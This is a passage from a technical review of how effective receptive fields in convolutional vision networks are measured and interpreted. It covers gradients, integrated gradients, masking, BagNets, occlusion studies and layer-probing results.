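A pixel with a small gradient can also matter as part of a group. In a Gaussian field with a sigma of 20 pixels, where every gradient is positive and the image is large enough to contain the field, the share of total influence beyond a distance R from the centre is exp(−R²/2σ²). This puts 13.5% of the influence more than 2 sigma from the centre. No single pixel there has more than 13.5% of the central pixel's gradient, and a pixel at 3 sigma has only about 1%, but together these outer pixels have about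 340 times the central pixel's influence. If they all brighten by the same small amount, the unit's output changes 13.5% as much as it would if the whole image brightened by that amount.

Even the pixels below the 4.55% threshold, which the ERF size leaves out, together have as much influence as 114 central pixels.

This depends on the pixels changing together. If those beyond 2 sigma change by independent random amounts of the same typical size, most of their effects cancel, and the unit's typical change is about 71 times smaller. Image noise is closer to this independent case, while a darker background is closer to the pixels changing together.

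The signs of the gradients also matter. In a trained network, the outer pixels usually have a mixture of positive and negative gradients, so the effects of brightening them all equally partly cancel. Brightening the pixels with positive gradients and darkening the others would make the effects add up without cancelling. A map of absolute, squared or rectified gradients omits the signs, so it can't be used to predict the effect of either change.

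In *Deformable ConvNets v2*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018) use ERF maps to compare the influence of individual pixels, but caution that the maps do not reflect "the structured influence of full image regions".

### Saturation in GoogLeNet

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that saturation is common in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. They took 30 random images and multiplied every pixel by a number α, raising each image from black at α = 0 to its original brightness at α = 1, and tracked the score of the top class. The score levelled off for every image, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The scores before the softmax, the final step that turns them into probabilities, levelled off too.

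The inner layers are more relevant to receptive fields. In the deepest layer that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the activations for the dimmed and original images was below 0.01 for every α above 0.6. This is weak evidence of saturation by itself, because cosine distance ignores the overall scale of the activations. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the image by α multiplies every activation by α, so the cosine distance would be zero throughout even if no unit had saturated. But they report that ordinary distance, which does depend on scale, also flattened.

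For example, GoogLeNet labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the high gradients in the altered image were still outside the camera.

The example exaggerates the problem for ERF measurements because it used the gradient of the probability after the softmax. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.006 at p = 0.9938, roughly 40 times smaller than its maximum of 0.25. This small slope shrinks the gradient before it reaches the network's last layer. ERF measurements usually start from a unit inside the network, so they avoid this step.

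Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients for important features saturate only after the network has learned those features well. If they are right, saturation might partly explain an ERF that narrows during training, and the unit could still depend on the pixels that seem to have dropped out. They didn't test their suggestion, and their measurements, published in 2016, cover only one image classifier.

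Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over all the dimmed versions of the image and multiplies it by the pixel's value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

These scores add up to the difference between the unit's value on the image and its value on a black image. The saturated unit has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full effect. When either of two inputs is enough, each gets 0.5. The black border pixel gets zero, but so does every other black pixel, including those on a black cat. The silent unit that needs two inputs still gives zero for both, because none of the dimmed images activates it.

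On 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest integrated gradients lowered the top score more than blacking out the 5,000 with the highest ordinary gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that these images are often unnatural, so a score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like them in training. They also acknowledge that a single number per pixel can't represent a conjunction.

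### Replacing parts of the image

The most direct way to test whether a network's output depends on part of an image is to replace that part and run the network again. Testing one pixel at a time is slow, so researchers commonly mask patches of 5×5 or 10×10 pixels, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes. A 224×224 image then takes about 2,000 or 500 runs, respectively, but the resulting map is coarser.

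A patch of uniform colour also introduces edges that were not in the photograph, and early layers respond strongly to edges. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) estimates receptive fields with a softer mask, which blends the image towards the local average brightness using a Gaussian weight that fades out smoothly. It moves the mask across the image in steps of two pixels and records how much the network's features change.

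The replacement value can change the result considerably. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) reports how much of the image an explanation tool called ReX selected, on average, for ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet. At a threshold of 0.9, the selected region for the same network covered 11% of the image when the masking value was zero, 13% when it was the average, and 22% when it was the maximum.

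*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) redefines the effective receptive field as a map of how much each image patch contributed to a feature's activation on a particular image. Any attribution method can supply the contributions. The network studied is a vision transformer, which can combine information from the whole image at every layer, so where a feature is active is a poor guide to what caused it. One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

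They tested the maps by inserting patches into a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. AttnLRP, which passes a feature's value back through the network in shares, performed better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and a fourth method. *Respect the model* (2024) had already built an ERF from similar shares, based on how much the features at each position contribute to those in the next layer. The insertion test favours patches that restore the feature on a blank background, so its results also depend on what replaces the missing patches.

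### Error-bounded saliency regions

Zhu and colleagues tried to repair the measure for convolutional networks by looking for the smallest part of an image that gives nearly the same response as the whole. They call it the error-bounded saliency region. If M is a mask that keeps some pixels and sets the rest to zero, the problem is

$$\min \lVert M \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\big(N(I),\, N(I \odot M)\big) < \varepsilon,$$

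where I is the image, N(I) is the response, L measures the difference between two responses, and ‖M‖₁ is the number of pixels kept. Earlier methods minimised a weighted sum of the error and the area. The error could then differ from one network to another, which made the sizes of their regions hard to compare.

An exact solution is impractical, so the search has two steps. It first enlarges a square around the chosen position until the pixels inside reproduce the response within the bound. It then divides the square into small patches of similar pixels and repeatedly removes the patch whose loss raises the error least, stopping when any further removal would push the error past the bound. The resulting region may not be the smallest possible.

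The method handles two of the difficult cases well. A saturated pixel stays in the region if setting it to zero would change the response, and masking many weak pixels together reveals their combined effect. But the region contains only enough pixels to reproduce the response, so it may leave out some that matter. If either of two patches is enough, the search removes one and keeps the other. The region is empty for the silent unit that needs two inputs, because a blank image also gives a response of zero.

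The bound is also looser than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues define the error as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors and set ε to 0.1. Two vectors of equal length can differ by up to 45% of that length and still meet the bound, and doubling every feature gives an error of zero. The measure has to be computed over all the channels at a position, because the cosine similarity between any two positive values of a single unit is 1.

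They applied the method to object detectors and found that the region for a unit on an object could include irrelevant background. They show pictures of the regions but do not report their sizes.

### Measures based on information

Another approach is to measure how much information a unit's activation gives about a pixel. This measure is zero for pixels in the black border, because they never vary. But it can be above zero for a pixel outside the TRF, if that pixel is correlated with pixels inside the TRF.

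Such measures are also difficult to calculate. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that mutual information, the standard measure, is hard to estimate for deep layers with many values and that the results depend heavily on the estimator. It instead trains a decoder that takes a convolutional layer's output and reconstructs the input patch the layer read. The quality of the reconstruction depends partly on the type of decoder, so it measures the information that this decoder can extract. The method also covers one layer at a time, so it does not show which image pixels a unit many layers later depends on.

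### The case for the gradient

Every alternative to the gradient has drawbacks and makes its own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The gradient at least does not require choosing replacement values for pixels. It also covers every pixel in one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients takes a pass for each dimmed image and masking takes a run for each patch.

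In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, each unit responds linearly to small changes in the image, until a ReLU switches on or off or a different value becomes the maximum in a pooling window. Within this linear range, the signed gradients give the exact effect of changing any number of pixels at once, including all those with small gradients in the outer part of the receptive field. The range may be small in a deep network with many units near zero.

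Averaging over images helps when a gradient is zero on some images but not others. If x in the saturated unit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 on half of the images and the average is 0.5, so the pixel appears in the ERF. If the two inputs to ReLU(x + y − 1.5) are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the unit is active only on the quarter of images where both are 1, so each input has an average gradient of 0.25. Averaging also smooths out the sparse, irregular pattern that Kim and colleagues found in the gradients of single images.

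The average describes the unit's behaviour across the dataset, so it cannot show what the unit depended on in one photograph. Averaging also does not help when the problem is the same in every image. If x always lies between 1 and 2, the saturated unit has an average gradient of zero, although setting x to 0 would remove its response. Similarly, a border pixel that is black in every photograph keeps its gradient of 5 no matter how many photographs go into the average.

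## What can be claimed about the pixels a unit uses

Papers about trained networks often describe a unit as looking at a certain patch, or a network as ignoring the background. An averaged gradient is not enough to support such claims. A few follow from the list of layers alone, but testing most of them requires changing the image and running the network again.

### Pixels that cannot affect the unit

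Only the TRF can show that a unit cannot respond to a pixel, since a zero gradient or an edit without effect leaves other images and other edits untested. In most deep classifiers, the TRF is wider than the image, so it rules out very few pixels. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks whose TRFs exclude almost all of the image. These networks, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions in place of most of the 3×3 ones, which limits the TRF of the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. At each position, the network computes 2,048 features from the patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for each class. The network then averages the scores over all positions. Because the patches are combined only through this average, each patch's contribution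 to the prediction can be calculated exactly, even though the prediction depends on the whole image.

With 17×17-pixel patches, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33×33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a 224×224-pixel image, this rose to 87.6%. Kim and colleagues list 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

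The heatmaps also show that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. In a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, relations between features more than 33 pixels apart cannot have contributed to the score. Certified defences against local changes to an image rely on the same hard bound, since an altered patch can affect only the units whose TRFs overlap it.

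Brendel and Bethge used masking to test whether ordinary networks also rely on small, separate patches. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches changes a class score by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each patch alone. To check for this in other networks, they divided images into squares, masked every second square in every second row, and correlated the joint change with the sum of the separate changes. For VGG-16, the two agreed closely once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

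This is evidence about how VGG-16 combines parts of an image, but it does not show that its units have small receptive fields. A unit that only added up pixels from the whole image would pass the test perfectly. The width of the squares and the gaps between them also increase together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Correlation ignores constant factors, so it would be perfect even if the joint change were always half the sum.

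Their other masking test is more informative about individual pixels. They masked 100 patches of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability of the leading class. In VGG-16 it fell to 0.37 when they chose the patches by VGG-16's own gradients, and to 0.15 when they used the heatmap of the 17-pixel BagNet. In ResNet-152 it fell to 0.60 and 0.37 respectively. The heatmap of a different network with a tiny receptive field was therefore a better predictor of which pixels mattered than the tested network's own gradients.

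### Crops of the most active images

To show what a unit responds to, researchers often find the images that activate it most and crop each one to the unit's TRF. The crop contains every pixel that could have affected the unit, but many of them may have had almost no effect. For the last pooling layer of VGG-16, the variance rule gives an ERF with about a third of the crop's area. In a deep ResNet, the crop is often the entire photograph. If every crop shows a dog on a lawn, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to dogs, muzzles or grass.

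Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much smaller the relevant region is. They used two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000 and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different 11×11 patch in each copy. They mapped the change in activation at each location, centred the maps on the position of the unit's strongest response, and averaged them. The last two columns below are calculated from the average of the two networks.

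| Layer | TRF in pixels | Measured width, scene network | Measured width, object network | Measured width ÷ TRF | Share of the TRF's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 0.94 | 88% |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 0.55 | 31% |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 0.46 | 21% |
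| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 0.36 | 13% |

For units in the last pooling layer, a crop the size of the TRF has about 7.5 times the area of the measured region. From the second pooling layer to the last, the measured width grows by a factor of 1.9 and the TRF width by a factor of 2.9. The variance rule, applied to AlexNet's layer list, predicts that sigma grows by a factor of 2.1. Covering parts of real photographs and counting paths therefore give similar growth, even though the first measures the effect of replacing pixels and the second measures the effect of changing them slightly.

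The ± values, presumably the spread between units, are large in the later layers, so a crop to the layer's average width would cut off part of the region for some units and include unneeded pixels for others. The method is also coarse, because an 11-pixel patch affects a unit as soon as its edge enters the field. It covers only one patch at a time, so it misses any region whose content another region can replace.

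*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) applied a similar procedure to VGG-16 inside an object detector and found an ERF about 104 pixels wide where the TRF is 196 pixels. The variance rule gives an ERF size of 117 pixels for the last convolution, which has that TRF.

Zhou and colleagues also tested what a whole network needed to recognise a scene. They removed labelled objects from a photograph one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the score least, and stopped when the network no longer gave the correct label. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. This result supports the claim that the network used the bed, whereas a crop containing a bed cannot.

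Gradient maps can't easily support such a claim either. In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) propose a training method that they say directs a network towards object pixels and away from the background. They compute the absolute gradients of a central and a corner position in the network's output, average each over all image pixels, and report the difference between the two averages. For an EfficientNet, one of a family of compact classifiers, this difference rose from 0.108 to 0.447.

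However, this compares two output positions, not two groups of pixels. The central position could be sensitive mainly to background pixels and still give a high value. The difference also grows if all the gradients grow. The tests on altered data are better evidence. Accuracy rose by up to 5% on datasets such as Waterbirds, which combines birds with misleading backgrounds.

### Distant pixels that change a prediction

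Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether distant pixels can change a network's output. Readers of an ERF map may conclude that pixels outside the field cannot. The experiments used street scenes in which a network labels every pixel. An algorithm slightly changed static parts of the scene, such as the road, so that the network would label cars and pedestrians as background. Nakka and Salzmann then restricted the changes to pixels at least a certain distance from every moving object.

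In a plain fully convolutional network, the changes succeeded on 64% of the target pixels with no minimum distance, 2% with a minimum of 50 pixels, and none with a minimum of 100. In PSANet, which has an attention component that connects every position to every other, they succeeded on 65% at 100 pixels and 47% at 150. A network with dilated convolutions fell in between, with 22% at 50 pixels and 3% at 100.

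In the plain network, changing pixels in the outer part of the TRF had almost no effect, even when an algorithm searched for changes that would have one. The network's ResNet layers probably give it a TRF that extends more than 200 pixels from the centre, since the narrowest torchvision ResNet TRF is 427 pixels wide. In PSANet, the TRF is the whole image, and distant pixels clearly could change the result. A Gaussian derived for stacked convolutions does not describe PSANet's attention component, so it is not a reason to dismiss distant pixels there.

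These changes were also far from typical, because the algorithm chose their signs to make many small effects add up. The experiment therefore shows what distant pixels can do in the worst case. Nakka and Salzmann measured distance from the nearest moving object, so most of the target pixels were farther from the changes than the stated minimum.

Three papers from 2026 examine more ordinary changes to the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* placed objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds and found that recognition fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points across models. When the models were given only the background, about a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* tested how well models retrieve matching objects from a collection. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, kept only 66% of its accuracy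 when given the object's pixels alone. The paper attributes this to an ERF that spans much of the image, so that features at the object's position already include information from its surroundings.

*ContextShift* (2026) found that object detectors tended to propose fewer objects when the background changed, instead of proposing the same ones with less confidence. Performance was best when object and background were moderately compatible, and fell as compatibility became very low or very high.

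These results are good evidence that convolutional networks use context. But replacing the whole background changes pixels next to the object as well as distant ones, so the experiments do not show that pixels outside the ERF cause the effect. A cut-out object on a plain background also looks unlike the training photographs, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained 160 versions of a U-Net to trace blood vessels in microscope images of mouse brains and in photographs of the retina. As they enlarged the kernels, the measured ERF levelled off at around 20 pixels. They then trained one of the networks on separate patches of different sizes. On the microscope images, accuracy reached its maximum with patches only 32 pixels wide. On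 the retinal photographs, it kept rising with patch size.

In a 32-pixel patch, only about 14% of the pixels have their complete 20-pixel field inside the patch, so the microscope result suggests that the network did not need even its whole ERF on those images. Larger patches did help on the retinal images. Small patches cut off the fields of pixels near their borders in both datasets, so this alone is unlikely to explain why only the retinal images benefited. Dos Santos Silva and Comin suggest that the retina's overall layout helps, including the optic disc and the placement of large vessels, but they say the reason is unclear.

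This experiment trained a new network for each patch size, so it measures which information is useful. To show that pixels outside the measured ERF do not matter to a given network, one would have to replace all of them, try several different replacements, and find that the unit's value hardly changes.

### Field size and accuracy

Another common claim is that a larger receptive field makes a better network. It comes partly from the logarithmic relation between TRF and accuracy that Araujo and colleagues found across their set of classifiers in 2019. They were cautious about the cause because depth, width, skip connections and normalisation had changed over the same years. In support of the idea, they noted that MobileNet, which has a larger receptive field than VGG-16, is only slightly less accurate, although VGG-16 uses 27 times as many operations. They called for experiments that vary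 kernel size and stride within one architecture.

BagNets partly meet that request, because they share a design and differ mainly in the size of their kernels. Widening the receptive field from 17 to 33 pixels raised top-five accuracy by 7.1 points, and widening it to the 427 pixels of an ordinary ResNet-50 added another 5.3. The gain per doubling of the field therefore fell from 7.4 points to 1.4. The comparison is imperfect because replacing 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels also removes weights.

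Kim and colleagues compared nine networks in 2021, all with fields wider than the image. The rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and field size, calculated from their tables, are 0.35 for the TRF and −0.45 for the fitted sigma of the ERF. After fine-tuning on Caltech-101, they are 0.20 and −0.08. With nine networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither field predicts accuracy here.

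The two studies are compatible because Araujo and colleagues' set includes networks whose fields are smaller than the image, and BagNets also suggest that a larger field helps in that range. Once the field is wider than the image, a layer's width and number of parallel groups seem to matter more, and neither changes the TRF. The benefit of larger kernels also depends on the task. They continue to help scene segmentation after classification has stopped improving, whereas in dos Santos Silva and Comin's vessel networks, accuracy levelled off once the average kernel was about 3 pixels wide. Removing the pooling layers from those networks shrank their ERF without a significant loss of accuracy.

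### Layers that add nothing

A more specific prediction has held up better. In *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021), Mats Richter and colleagues proposed that a convolutional layer improves a classifier only if it can combine parts of the image that its inputs have not already combined. They use the term "border layer" for the first layer whose input already has a TRF wider than the image, and predict that this layer and all later ones are useless.

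In VGG-16 on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, the TRF is 32 pixels after the sixth convolution, 40 after the seventh and 44 after the pooling layer that follows. By the rule, the eighth convolution is the border layer, and the last six of the thirteen convolutions should add nothing.

To test the prediction, Richter and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. If the probes stop improving, the later layers are not bringing the network closer to a solution. In four VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, probe accuracy rose until the border layer and then stayed flat. The same happened on a second dataset of 32-pixel images, in a ResNet-18 without skip connections, and in a VGG-19 with dilated kernels.

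Networks with parallel routes have several field sizes at each layer. In two networks built to test this, the smallest field predicted where the probes levelled off, while the largest had no visible relation to it. The smallest field also worked for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. If the smallest field is used to find the border layer, ResNet-50 has none on 224-pixel images, because the route through the skip connections gives every layer a field of at most 75 pixels. This fits the accuracy figures of Kim and colleagues, which rise from 76.1% for ResNet-50 to 78.3% for ResNet-152.

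Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks did not move the point where the probes levelled off, even though these blocks make the TRF global in the strict sense. The region covered by the kernels is therefore a better predictor of that point than the strict TRF.

Richter and colleagues then replaced the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier. Average accuracy over ten training runs improved for every network. They also removed the first two downsampling steps from the ResNets, which divides the TRF by four. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.61% to 91.95% for ResNet-18 and from 82.76% to 92.21% for ResNet-34.

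Some of the improvement may come from a finer final grid rather than from the receptive field. With all its downsampling, a ResNet shrinks a 32×32-pixel image to a single position, where eight of the nine weights in a 3×3 kernel multiply only padding. Without the first two downsampling steps, the last grid is 4×4. With this change, ResNet-18 needed 14 times as many operations per image.

It is also unclear whether the border depends on the TRF or the ERF. The variance rule with equal weights gives VGG-16 an ERF size of 29 pixels at the input of the eighth convolution and 41 at the input of the ninth. A rule based on the ERF would therefore put the border one layer later than a rule based on the TRF, which is too small a difference to detect with the probes.

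Finally, image size is only a proxy for object size. *Size Matters*, an earlier preprint from the same group, placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The late layers of ResNet-18 contributed as little as they did with the original 32-pixel images. Enlarging the pictures themselves to 160 pixels spread the processing over more layers. ResNet-18 classified 84.6% of the pictures correctly at 32 pixels, 92.8% at 224 and 86.8% at 1,024, although enlarging a picture adds no detail. A network seems to do best when its receptive fields match the size of the objects, and a larger field helps only if the current one is too small for them.

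### One unit in ResNet-50

In torchvision's ResNet-50, with a 224×224-pixel photograph as input, a channel at the middle position of the final 7×7 grid has a TRF 427 pixels wide. Given the strides and padding, the TRF's centre is at row 96 and column 96, counting from 0, so it runs from pixel −117 to pixel 309 along each axis and contains the whole photograph. From the architecture alone, we can therefore conclude only that every pixel might matter.

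The receptive field of the unit in the top-left corner of the same grid ends at pixel 213, so the unit cannot respond to anything in the last ten rows or columns, which hold about 9% of the photograph's pixels. This is true of every channel at that position, before and after training.

For the middle position, the averaged gradient also describes typical sensitivity. The Gaussian that Kim and colleagues fitted has a sigma of 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. If the Gaussian is centred on the TRF, a pixel 100 pixels from the centre has about 29% of the central pixel's sensitivity. Pixels within 75 pixels of the centre make up 35% of the photograph and account for about 60% of the influence inside it. By the usual 4.55% threshold, about 99% of the photograph belongs to the ERF, so here the ERF excludes hardly any more pixels than the TRF does.

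These figures are averages over all 2,048 channels and many photographs. They support a statement such as "responses at this position are usually most sensitive to small changes near row 96 and column 96". Making the same statement about a single channel would require measuring that channel's gradient separately. Even then, its average over many photographs would not show what produced the channel's response to a given picture.

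Suppose the channel responds strongly to a photograph of a kingfisher on a branch, and a researcher suspects that the beak is responsible. The researcher would need to replace the beak, run the network again and record the unit's new value. The test needs several replacements, including a grey patch, a blurred beak and plumage from other birds. Replacing patches of the same size elsewhere in the photograph would show whether the unit reacts to any disturbance. Replacing the beak and the eye together would show whether either can make up for the loss of the other. To check the background, the researcher would keep the bird and change the scene behind it several times.

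If the results came out that way, the researcher could write that, in this photograph, removing the beak by any of these methods eliminated most of the unit's response, while changing the branch and the water behind it made little difference.
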